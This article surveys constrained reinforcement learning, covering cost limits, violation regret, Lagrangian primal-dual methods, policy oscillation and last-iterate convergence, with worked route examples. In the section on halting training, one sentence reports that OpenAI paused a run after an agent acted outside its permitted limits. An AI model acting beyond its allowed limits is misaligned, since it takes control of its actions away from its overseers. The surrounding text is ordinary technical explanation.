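# Safety guarantees and learning speed in constrained reinforcement learning

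## Reinforcement learning with a limit on cost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second measurement, called cost, and the agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping cost under a limit. A delivery robot, for example, might earn reward for each parcel it delivers and incur cost for each collision. Algorithms for this problem differ in how strongly they guarantee that cost stays under the limit, and in how much experience the agent needs before it performs well.

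At each time step the environment is in some state, such as a robot's position and speed. The agent picks an action, receives a reward and a cost, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The rule may be random. For example, the agent might turn left 70% of the time in a given state and right otherwise. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, after which the agent starts again.

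To compare policies, researchers add up the rewards of an episode. They usually weight a reward t steps in the future by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The weighted sum is the return. Chance affects both the environment and the agent's choices, so the return varies between episodes. The usual aim is therefore to maximise the expected return, its average over the possible outcomes. They sum costs in the same way. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step forever comes to 100, so a limit on discounted cost has to be set on that scale.

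### The constrained Markov decision process

A decision problem with states, actions and rewards is a Markov decision process if the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds costs and a limit. The standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, and most later work keeps its basic form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

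Here π is the policy, $J_r(\pi)$ its expected return, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost and d the cost limit. Both expectations average over the random starting state and everything that happens afterwards. A policy that meets the limit is called feasible. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. Some papers reverse the sign. For example, *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) requires a "utility" to stay above a threshold, which is equivalent. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes how other formulations relate.

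If the transition probabilities, rewards and costs of a small CMDP are already known, a linear program can find the best policy without any learning, because expected reward and expected cost are both linear in how often the policy visits each state-action pair. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) sets out the learning problem, in which the agent knows none of these three functions and has to estimate what it needs from its own episodes.

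### Why cost is separate from reward

Instead of setting a constraint, a designer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens, but a penalty that is too small won't deter the agent. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for constrained agents, came with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, the car does best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

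Designers have to choose a penalty, which is a different kind of quantity from the level of safety they want. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody can work out the right penalty from that level before running the algorithm. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, while too severe a one may stop the agent from learning the task. They add that even a penalty with the right end result does not constrain what the agent does during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent facing a collision penalty of −100 may still choose the collision if it expects more reward that way, or if its estimates are poor in unfamiliar states.

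Experiments confirm that penalty weights can be hard to choose, though the difficulty depends on the task. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a search over penalty weights in a navigation task. When the only requirement was an easy one, that the agent look at a marker 90% of the time, every weight tested produced an agent that met it, and many of these agents also performed well. With three behavioural requirements, the researchers trained agents under 343 combinations of weights and found no policy that both met the requirements and performed well. Weights also transfer poorly from one simulated robot to another. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), the same weights led to very different behaviour in different robots, often with poor results where the attainable reward was low.

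In *Position*, a paper on deep learning generally, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) also object to penalties because they weaken accountability. An outsider can check a stated limit and see when it is relaxed. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement just as much but looks like routine tuning. They do not claim that every objective should become a constraint, and they accept that penalties may suit soft preferences better.

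Penalties can also work for stricter requirements if designed carefully. *RLVP* (2026) describes conditions under which penalties on an agent's intermediate steps are reliable. One is that the reward for completing the task remains the main learning signal. With the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing useful.

Designers who separate cost from reward must still decide what the cost should measure. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, so constraints only move the problem from one function to the other. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They also conjecture that costs carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a cost for striking a person applies whatever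 the robot is building. Even if they are right, a guarantee about expected cost covers only the harms that the cost function measures.

### A two-route example

The smallest useful CMDP has one decision. In each episode the agent chooses between two routes to the same destination:

| Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 0 | 0 |

The cost limit d is 0.5. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the short route. Its expected reward and expected cost both equal p. The largest p within the cost limit is 0.5, so the best policy takes each route half the time.

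Neither deterministic policy does as well. Always taking the short route has an expected cost of 1, which breaks the limit, while always taking the long route meets the limit but earns nothing. The optimal policy earns 0.5 on average and its expected cost equals the limit, but every episode on the short route costs twice the limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the designer measures violation, which the CMDP does not specify.

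The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses almost the same example and gives a general result from Altman's book. In a finite CMDP with n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states, so an agent with a single cost limit needs to randomise in at most one state. Ruling out randomness makes the problem harder. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

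Randomness is less necessary in continuous problems. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that deterministic policies are enough there under an added assumption. The two-route example suggests why. If the starting position varied continuously, the agent could take the short route from half the positions and the long route from the rest, with no random draw.

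The example also shows how a fixed penalty fails. If the designer subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, the agent maximises (1 − λ)p. For λ below 1 it always takes the short route, and for λ above 1 it always takes the long one. At λ = 1 every value of p scores the same, so the correct policy, p = 0.5, ties with infeasible ones such as p = 0.9. The blog post uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right λ turns a CMDP into an ordinary problem.

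In some problems, no fixed coefficient on the constrained quantity makes the constrained solution even tie for the minimum. Ramirez and colleagues consider minimising cos(x) on the interval from 0 to π/2, subject to sin(x) ≤ ε for some ε strictly between 0 and 1. The constrained solution is inside the interval, where sin(x) = ε. If sin(x) is instead added to the objective with a fixed coefficient, the minimum is always at one of the two ends.

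A designer could instead penalise only the amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit. In the two-route example, with a quadratic penalty of ρ(p − 0.5)² for p above 0.5, the best policy has p = 0.5 + 1/(2ρ) when ρ is at least 1. With ρ = 10, the agent takes the short route 55% of the time. The excess shrinks as ρ grows but never reaches zero. *CSPO* (2026) states more generally that smooth penalties typically need an infinite coefficient to match the constrained problem exactly. A penalty proportional to the excess, ρ(p − 0.5), gives exactly 0.5 here for any ρ above 1. In larger problems, a proportional penalty needs further conditions to give an exact match, and large coefficients make the learning signal noisier.

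These results bear on Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising one cumulative reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) studies a class of problems that includes CMDPs and shows that a reward function fixed over time cannot, in general, express these problems. A reward that changes during training can still help, and many of the fast methods use one.

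### Many tasks at once

A CMDP limits an average, so the best action in one state can depend on how often episodes begin in another. In the blog post's example with a left and a right state, moving from left to right earns reward but uses up the constraint's allowance, and starting on the right adds to it. If every episode starts on the left, the best policy never moves. If a quarter of them start on the right, it moves with probability one third.

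The same averaging appears when an agent has to learn many tasks. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define a contextual CMDP as a family of CMDPs indexed by a parameter x, the context. The tasks share their states, actions and discount factor, but transitions, rewards, costs and starting states may all vary with x. The agent observes x and can act on it. A target distribution φ fixes how often each task occurs, and the problem becomes

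$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\varphi}\big[V_r^{\pi}(x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\varphi}\big[V_c^{\pi}(x)\big] \le d$$

where $V_r^{\pi}(x)$ and $V_c^{\pi}(x)$ are the expected return and expected cost of the policy in task x.

The main example is a maze with hazards. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and incurs a cost when it passes through a hazard. The context specifies where the goal is and how close the agent must come to it, and the target tasks place the goal along the top of the maze.

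The limit applies to the average over tasks. Two equally likely tasks with expected costs of 0.9 and 0.1 meet a limit of 0.5, although the first task alone exceeds it. The average also depends on which tasks the agent faces, so a policy that is feasible on the target distribution may not be feasible on the tasks it trains on. This matters in a curriculum, where the agent trains on a sequence of distributions that leads from easier tasks to the target ones.

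### What a guarantee has to state

"This algorithm is safe" is too vague to check. A usable guarantee has to state:

- the quantity it bounds, such as expected total cost per episode
- the period it covers, such as every training episode, or only the policy at the end
- the confidence with which the bound holds
- the assumptions behind the proof.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, prove a theorem that has all of these. With probability 1 − δ, expected discounted cost is at most d in every training episode, for a small δ that the user chooses.

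The theorem assumes that random disturbances follow a Gaussian distribution and that the dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, at rates with known bounds. The dynamics must also belong to a mathematical class that makes it possible to generalise from limited data. The uncertainty estimates from the agent's statistical model must be correct, and the agent needs a safe prior policy, one that meets the cost limit before learning begins. If any of these assumptions fails in a real robot, the theorem no longer applies, though the robot may still behave safely.

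Many practical methods have much weaker safety guarantees. According to *ProSh* (2025), Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty during training, can converge toward a safe policy but have no formal guarantee of safety, either during training or for the policy they return. Experimental results may still give an engineer good reason to use one.

Safety guarantees can slow learning because they limit the data an agent can collect. An agent improves by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of those actions may have high costs. Suppose the agent in the two-route example knows that the long route has zero cost but has never taken the short one. If it also knows that no route costs more than 1, it can try the short route in half of its episodes and be sure that its expected cost stays within 0.5. If it knows only that no route costs more than 10, it can try the short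 route in just one episode in twenty with the same guarantee, so it gathers data on that route a tenth as fast. An agent that ignores the limit at first could take the short route every time and learn its cost almost immediately, but it would exceed the limit while doing so.

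## What satisfying the constraint means, and when

An agent that exceeds the cost limit early in training may still finish with a policy that meets it. Whether the agent satisfied the constraint depends on whether the limit applied during training or only afterwards. Papers also differ on whether low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones, whether the limit applies to an average or to every episode, whether it applies to every task, and whether the guarantee covers a single policy or the algorithm that produces policies.

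### Adding up violations during training

The policy changes as the agent learns, so its expected cost changes too. Suppose an agent trains for four episodes under a limit of 1, and the policies it uses have expected costs of 0, 2, 0 and 2. One way to total the violations is to subtract the limit from each cost and add the results, which gives −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The agent has no violation on this signed measure. Another way is to add only the amounts above the limit, which gives 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.

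Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define both totals and use the term "error cancellations" for what happens in the signed one. The positive-part total is the constraint violation regret. In learning theory, regret is the total amount by which a learner falls short of some standard over the whole of training, and here the standard is the cost limit. Koprulu and colleagues write it for an agent with many tasks:

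$$\mathrm{Reg}(L)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\varrho_l}\big[V_c^{\pi_l}(x)\big]-d\,\Big]_+ \qquad\text{where } [y]_+=\max(y,0)$$

L is the number of training episodes, $\pi_l$ the policy in episode l, and $\varrho_l$ the distribution of the task x in that episode. If there is only one task, the average over x drops out. A policy below the limit adds zero, so it cannot offset a policy above the limit.

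Small differences in notation can make it hard to tell which total a paper bounds. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) adds up the signed differences and then takes the positive part. This total is never negative, but episodes below the limit can still offset violations in other episodes. The table compares the three totals for some four-episode training runs with a limit of 1. The last column gives how much the fourth policy exceeds the limit.

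| Expected costs | Signed total | Positive part of the signed total | Constraint violation regret | Excess of the fourth policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Cancellation can make a learner that never settles on a good policy look perfect. Suppose the agent in the two-route example, where the limit is 0.5, alternates between always taking the short route and always taking the long one. Its expected costs are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and its expected rewards are the same. Both average 0.5, which is the cost limit and also the reward the best feasible policy earns, so its signed violation and its signed shortfall in reward return to zero after every second episode. Its constraint violation regret, however, grows by 0.5 every two episodes. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and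 colleagues (2024) make the general point that an algorithm can have zero signed regret and still be unsafe in every second episode.

Most theorems in this area show that regret is sublinear, which means it grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If regret is at most 10√L after L episodes, for example, it is at most 1,000 after 10,000 episodes and 10,000 after a million. The bound on the average excess per episode falls from 0.1 to 0.01, although the total can keep growing. A bound on the positive-part total also limits the number of bad episodes, which a bound on the signed total does not. If the positive-part total is at most 1,000, at most 2,000 episodes can exceed the limit by 0.5 or more.

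For some years, slower methods had the stronger proven guarantees. Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms for small CMDPs. They bounded the positive-part total for the two that solve a linear program before each episode. For the other two, which adjust a penalty during training as many practical methods do, they could bound only the signed total. They left open whether a better proof was possible. Müller and colleagues argue that the standard penalty-adjusting method really does behave worse, because its policies swing between violating the constraint and being too cautious. They changed the method to damp these swings and proved that its positive-part regret is sublinear. In their experiments in simple environments, the modified method had sublinear regret and the standard one did not.

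Cancellation is sometimes appropriate. If cost measures fuel and the operator has a yearly allowance, only the sum matters, so a day of low use makes up for a day of high use. Efroni and colleagues describe "conservative exploration" algorithms that rely on cancellation. These follow a known baseline policy for a while to build up a budget, then use it for exploratory actions. The signed total is also the right measure for a mixture policy, which picks one of the training policies at random and follows it. In the run with costs 0, 2, 0 and 2, the mixture has an expected cost of exactly 1. But for harms such as vehicle crashes, Müller and colleagues object that driving too cautiously in the next episode does not compensate for hitting a wall in this one.

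### Total violation and the final policy

Regret at the end of training is a sum over everything the agent did while learning, whereas the final policy's violation is the expected excess cost per episode from then on.

Regret during training can be small while the final policy's violation is large, and vice versa. Suppose an agent trains for 10,000 episodes under a limit of 1. Its expected cost is 3 in each of the first 1,000 episodes and 1 in each of the rest. Its regret is 2,000, but its final policy meets the limit. A second agent has an expected cost of 1 in all 10,000 episodes, and then a last update produces a policy with an expected cost of 6. Its regret is zero because it never used the new policy in training. Anyone who deploys that policy will exceed the limit by an average of 5 per episode.

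An algorithm with sublinear regret can still produce an unsafe final policy. If it exceeds the limit by 1 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, its regret after L episodes is about √L, but the violations never stop, and a developer who ends training on one of those episodes gets an unsafe policy. Last-iterate convergence excludes this pattern. Müller and colleagues define it to mean that the current policy's shortfall in reward and its excess cost both approach zero as training continues. They prove a result of this kind for settings where the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly. Even then, the policy may be slightly over the limit when training stops.

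With many tasks, the two quantities may also refer to different tasks, because regret is calculated on the distributions the agent trained on, while the final policy has to work on the target distribution. A delivery robot that trains only in empty corridors may have no regret and then collide with people in busy ones. Conversely, in Koprulu and colleagues' maze, CURROT, a curriculum method that ignores cost, produced final policies with zero cost on the target tasks but had high regret during training.

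Which quantity matters more depends mainly on where training takes place. In a simulator, a crash wastes little more than computing time, so a developer can let a simulated robot crash thousands of times and judge only the final policy, provided the simulator is realistic enough for the policy's measured safety to carry over to the real system. On a real system, violations during training cause harm, such as the collisions, damaged equipment and injured workers that Liu and colleagues mention. Müller and colleagues likewise consider the positive-part total crucial when there is no simulator and the agent must learn in the real environment. If an agent never stops learning, there is no final policy to judge, so only a guarantee that covers learning is useful.

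The length of deployment matters too. When a policy will run on thousands of machines, a small violation that remains after training can add up to more excess cost than a large one during training. A final policy that exceeds the limit by 0.01 per episode accumulates 10,000 units of excess cost over a million episodes, five times the regret of the agent that spent its first 1,000 episodes at a cost of 3.

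Regret also measures how an agent performs without determining when it stops learning. Efroni and colleagues contrast their setting with budgeted learning problems, in which learning stops once the agent has used up a fixed budget. Their own agents complete every episode however much they violate the constraint. A developer who can tolerate only limited damage therefore needs a separate rule for ending the run.

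Developers of large AI models must also decide when to halt training. OpenAI stopped a training run in September 2026 after an agent acted outside its permitted limits, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks.

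### Expected cost and the cost of each episode

Constraint violation regret is based on expected cost, so it can miss rare disasters. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 99% of episodes and 50 in the other 1%. Its expected cost is 0.5, so it satisfies a limit of 1 and adds nothing to regret, even though one episode in a hundred has a cost 50 times the limit. More training will not necessarily remove this variation between episodes. In the two-route example, even the best feasible policy exceeds the limit in half of its episodes.

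A learner with high regret and a learner with none can therefore produce the same observed costs. Suppose four episodes have costs of 0, 2, 0 and 2, again with a limit of 1. The agent may have alternated between a policy that always costs 0 and one that always costs 2, which gives a regret of 2. Or it may have used a single policy that costs 0 or 2 with equal probability. That policy has an expected cost of 1, so its regret is zero, although the harm in these four episodes was the same.

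Counting only positive parts stops a cautious policy from offsetting a costly one, but low-cost episodes still offset high-cost ones under the same policy. This weakens Müller and colleagues' vehicle example as an argument for their measure. A policy that sometimes hits a wall and otherwise drives very cautiously can have zero regret if its average cost is within the limit. A designer who wants to exclude such policies has to limit the cost of every episode, or at least the probability of a costly one.

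Expected cost is also harder to measure than the cost of an episode. Efroni and colleagues point out that an agent in an unknown environment can only estimate the constraint from the data so far. Taking the positive part of a noisy estimate makes regret look higher than it is. For example, using the cost of a single episode in place of the expected cost would give the coin-tossing policy an average regret of 0.5 per episode, when its true regret is zero. Averaging the cost over several episodes under the same policy reduces this error.

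A limit on the total cost of every episode can still be too weak if the agent must never enter certain states. Suppose a robot must never strike a person, each strike costs 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. A policy that strikes someone once, at step 300 of every episode, has a discounted cost of $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.05, so it meets a limit of 0.1 in every episode. Even without discounting, a limit of 1 would allow one strike per episode. The designer has to state separately that the robot must never enter those states, or set the limit to zero.

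### The average task and each task

Averaging over tasks can hide violations in the same way. Suppose an agent faces 100 equally likely contexts, and its policy has an expected cost of 0 in 90 and 5 in the other 10. The average is 0.5, which is within a limit of 1, but the cost in those 10 contexts is five times the limit. This policy adds nothing to the regret, because the formula averages over contexts before taking the positive part. If the formula took the positive part in each context before averaging, the policy would add 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 in every episode.

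Whether the average is good enough depends partly on whom the cost affects. If the contexts are delivery routes and the cost is wear on the robots, the robots' owner may reasonably care only about the average. But if the contexts are a hundred hospital wards and the cost is harm to patients, a safe average doesn't protect the patients in ten unsafe wards.

If the ten costly contexts grow from 10% of the agent's work to 30%, the average cost rises to 1.5 and the same policy no longer meets the limit. A policy that meets the limit in each context will still meet it however the mix changes, as long as no new contexts appear.

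Koprulu and colleagues limit the average cost in their definition of the problem, but their curriculum method trains only in contexts where it estimates that the current policy's expected cost is below a threshold. After training, they tested contexts one at a time. They divided the target region into a grid, put a goal in the centre of each cell, and required the agent to come as close to the goal as the strictest task requires. By the median over training runs, the agents reached the goals at zero cost, except for some goals just above the hazards in one of the three test environments.

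All of these experiments used a cost limit of zero, which removes much of the ambiguity about what satisfying the constraint means. Costs in these environments are never negative, so a policy can't offset later violations by staying below the limit earlier. For the same reason, an average cost of zero means that essentially every context and every episode has zero cost. With a positive limit, the interpretations can differ again, and an average within the limit wouldn't show whether the agent stays within it on each task.

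### One policy or the algorithm that produced it

A median over training runs describes an algorithm's typical result, but a developer normally deploys the policy from one run, which may be less safe than the median. Koprulu and colleagues tested their method without its first phase, which favours low-cost tasks early in training. In an environment where the agent has to push a box to a goal, the median final cost on the target tasks was still zero, but several runs ended with unsafe policies.

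Theorems about returned policies also describe the algorithm. Liu and colleagues define two standards, both of which require a reward close to the best that any feasible policy can earn. Under strict feasibility, the algorithm must return, with high probability, a policy whose expected cost is at most d. Under relaxed feasibility, the expected cost may exceed d by up to a small error ε. The probability in these definitions comes from chance during training, such as which states the agent visited. Once training ends, the policy's expected cost in a given environment is fixed, even if nobody knows whether it is within the limit.

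Suppose a strict guarantee holds with 95% probability and 100 developers each run the algorithm independently. The guarantee still allows up to five of them, on average, to get a policy that breaks the limit or earns too little, and it does not bound how far off these policies can be.

Choosing between runs can make failure more likely. If a developer trains 20 policies with the same guarantee, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A developer who then keeps the policy with the highest reward may well pick a failure, because policies that break the limit can earn more. In the two-route example, always taking the short route earns twice as much as the best feasible policy. The 95% figure applies to a run chosen in advance, so it does not cover a policy selected for its high reward.

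An algorithm with no safety guarantee can still return a policy that is well within the limit. A developer can check this by running the finished policy on new episodes and applying a statistical test, which does not depend on how the policy was trained.

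## Fast methods and the policy they leave at the end

Developers who want a constrained agent to learn quickly usually choose a Lagrangian method, which penalizes the constrained quantity and adjusts the weight of the penalty during training. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes these methods as dominant among algorithms that learn without a model of the environment. The classical guarantees for Lagrangian methods cover the average of all the policies from training, but developers normally deploy only the last one.

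### Putting a price on cost

The methods take their name from the Lagrangian, a function that combines reward with the constraint:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. A policy above the limit d loses λ for each unit of excess, and a policy below the limit gains λ for each unit to spare. Training alternates between two steps:

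1. Keep the price fixed and improve the policy on reward minus λ times cost. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a modified reward.
2. Measure the policy's expected cost and replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)), where η is a step size. The price rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it is below.

In optimisation theory the policy is the "primal" variable and the price the "dual" one, so many papers call these primal-dual methods.

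*SGPC* (2026) describes the usual version of the Lagrangian method for neural networks. Two networks, called critics, estimate an action's future reward and cost. A third, the actor, picks actions and learns to increase the reward estimate minus λ times the cost estimate. Developers can add this to most standard algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian adds it to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. SAC-Lagrangian adds it to soft actor-critic (SAC), which encourages random exploration and reuses old data. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, PPO-Lagrangian's updates are more stable but it needs more data, while SAC-Lagrangian's value estimates can be biased.

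The two-route example shows what can go wrong. The short route has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the long route has neither, and the cost limit is 0.5. With multiplier λ, the short route is worth 1 − λ and the long route is worth 0. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.6, and the agent always takes the route that is worth more at the current λ. Each round on the short route then raises λ by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and each round on the long route lowers it by 0.3.

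| Round | Price | Route | Cost | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Short | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Short | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Short | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | Short | 1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | Long | 0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.9 | Short | 1 | 1.2 |

From round 4 onwards the multiplier alternates between 0.9 and 1.2, so the policy flips every round. After 1,000 rounds the agent has taken the short route 502 times, and its average cost is 0.502, just above the limit of 0.5. But the policy in round 1,000 always takes the short route, at twice the allowed cost. If training had stopped one round earlier, the final policy would have been safe but earned no reward.

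A smaller step size doesn't help. With η = 0.06, the Lagrange multiplier ends up alternating between 0.99 and 1.02, and the route still changes every round. The developer also can't solve the problem by going back to an earlier policy, because none of the 1,000 policies takes each route half the time.

### Why the classical proofs cover a mixture

The average comes out right because the price keeps a running total of the excess cost. Each round adds η times the excess, and the floor at zero can only make the price higher than this total. Summing the updates over T rounds gives

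$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_c(\pi_t)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta}$$

In the example, the right-hand side after 1,000 rounds is 1.2/0.6 = 2, which is the difference between the 502 short trips and the 500 allowed. If λ never exceeds some λ_max, the average excess is at most λ_max/(ηT), which shrinks as training continues.

A similar argument works for reward. If the policy in each round is the best one at that round's price, it scores at least as well on the Lagrangian as the optimal feasible policy π*. Since π* is never over the limit,

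$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_t)\;\le\;-\lambda_t\big(J_c(\pi_t)-d\big)$$

The policy can therefore earn less than π* only in rounds when its cost is below the limit, and the multiplier λ falls in those rounds. Squaring the update for λ and summing over the T rounds bounds the average shortfall by λ₁²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2, where G is the largest gap between any policy's expected cost and the limit. With η proportional to 1/√T, both average errors shrink in proportion to 1/√T.

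These proofs require the Lagrange multiplier to stay bounded, and the bound depends on how far below the limit the expected cost can go. Ding and colleagues show that if some policy's expected cost is below the limit by ξ, the optimal multiplier is at most the reward lost by using that policy instead of π*, divided by ξ. In the two-route example, the long route gives up 0.5 in reward and its expected cost is 0.5 below the limit, so the bound is 1, exactly the multiplier at which the agent switches routes. The largest possible ξ is the Slater constant. If even the safest policy barely meets the limit, this constant is tiny and the multiplier may have to be very large.

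Both results let violations in some rounds be offset by slack in others, so they cover only the mixture policy, a random draw from the T training policies. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) raise two practical objections to the mixture policy in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. The developer has to store every policy from training, and the constraint holds only on average over the draw, so any single policy may violate it badly. If a company drew one policy for each of 100 delivery robots, about 50 would always take the short route.

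Merging the stored policies into one is easy in this example, where a single policy can take the short route 50.2% of the time. It is harder when an episode has many steps. Averaging the action probabilities in each state generally changes the expected cost, because some of the stored policies reach that state more often than others. The correct average weights each policy by how often it visits the state, and the developer would have to estimate that frequency for every policy.

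*Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes primal-dual methods as producing a policy that obeys the constraints at convergence, but not bounding violations during training. In the two-route example, the standard method never converges, so it doesn't guarantee even a final policy that obeys the constraints.

### Why the policy oscillates

Practical algorithms change the policy gradually instead of jumping to the best one, but they can still oscillate. Suppose the Lagrange multiplier is below 1 and the agent takes the short route more than half the time. The agent keeps shifting towards the short route while the multiplier rises. When the multiplier passes 1, the agent starts to shift back, but the multiplier keeps rising until the agent takes the short route less than half the time. The multiplier is then still above 1, so the agent keeps shifting away from the short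 route and overshoots.

At each update, the standard method multiplies an action's probability by an exponential function of its penalised value. With very small steps in the two-route example, the probability p of taking the short route and the penalty weight λ follow a closed loop around p = 0.5 and λ = 1 without converging to that point. Increasing both step sizes together only moves them around the loop faster. Müller and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, where a higher learning rate made the method oscillate faster without shrinking the swings.

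Müller and colleagues generated that problem at random but made cost high where reward was high, because the swings appear only when the two conflict. An agent that can earn most of the reward at low cost meets the constraint easily, so the penalty hardly matters. Their results therefore show what can happen in a difficult problem, and the swings may not appear in an easier one. They found that the standard method did better than their own on signed regret, which lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

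PID (proportional-integral-derivative) Lagrangian methods use control theory to try to stop the swings. The usual penalty weight, the Lagrange multiplier, reacts late because it is based on accumulated past violations. PID methods also adjust it according to the current violation and how fast that violation is changing.

The evidence on whether this works is mixed. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* describes PID control as solving the oscillation near the limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that PID methods still oscillate and often violate constraints, which they attribute to sensitivity to parameter settings and a remaining lag. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, the PID method hardly oscillated but earned far less reward than the best feasible policy. Low oscillation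 therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy, though the method's parameters may have been poorly suited to that problem.

### Guarantees for the final policy

Researchers have since changed the method to prove results about its last policy. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the goal as last-iterate convergence that works with several constraints and does not slow down as the numbers of states and actions grow.

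The most common change is to reward randomness. In the two-route example, suppose the agent also receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of randomness that is highest when both routes are equally likely. The best policy at price λ is then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau}}$$

With τ = 0.1, the agent takes the short route 73% of the time when the Lagrange multiplier is 0.9, 50% when it is 1, and 27% when it is 1.1. The bonus gives each multiplier a single best policy, and a small change in the multiplier changes the agent's behaviour only slightly. Without the bonus, all policies are equally good at a multiplier of 1, and even a tiny change makes the agent either always or never take the short route.

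Ding and colleagues combine this bonus with an update that pulls the multiplier λ towards zero, multiplying it by 1 − ητ before adding the excess cost. This damps the oscillation but leaves a small error. λ stops changing when the excess cost equals τλ, so with τ = 0.01 the final policy in the two-route example has an expected cost of about 0.51. They prove that the shortfall in reward and the excess cost are both at most ε after on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

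A developer can remove the remaining excess by training with a slightly lower limit. Ding and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε, setting the training limit some margin below the original gives a final policy that meets the original limit and earns within ε of the best reward. The developer has to find a suitable margin, and one that is too large lowers the reward.

They also analyse an "optimistic" method. In each round, it takes a trial step using the previous round's gradient (the estimated direction of improvement), then calculates a new gradient at the trial point and uses that to take the real step. This lookahead counteracts the lag. The number of updates grows with the square of log(1/ε), far more slowly than 1/ε⁶, but the proof relies on stronger assumptions, including that all optimal policies visit the states with the same frequencies. The speed also depends on constants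 that, according to Lu and colleagues, may be unbounded.

Ding and colleagues compared these two methods with the standard and PID methods, using the same step size for all four. The standard method kept oscillating and ended in violation of the limit. The regularised method, which has the entropy bonus, oscillated at first, then settled within the limit at a slightly lower reward than the best. The optimistic method hardly oscillated, met the limit and earned the most reward. The theory predicts this pattern, including the small loss of reward from the bonus.

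Their theorem for the regularised method covers one constraint, and they expected it to extend easily to several. Müller and colleagues found the extension harder because the usual argument for bounding each violation separately fails once the problem is regularised. They had to let the Lagrange multipliers range over a wider interval. Their result covers any number of constraints in episodes of fixed length, but the number of updates is of order 1/ε¹⁰.

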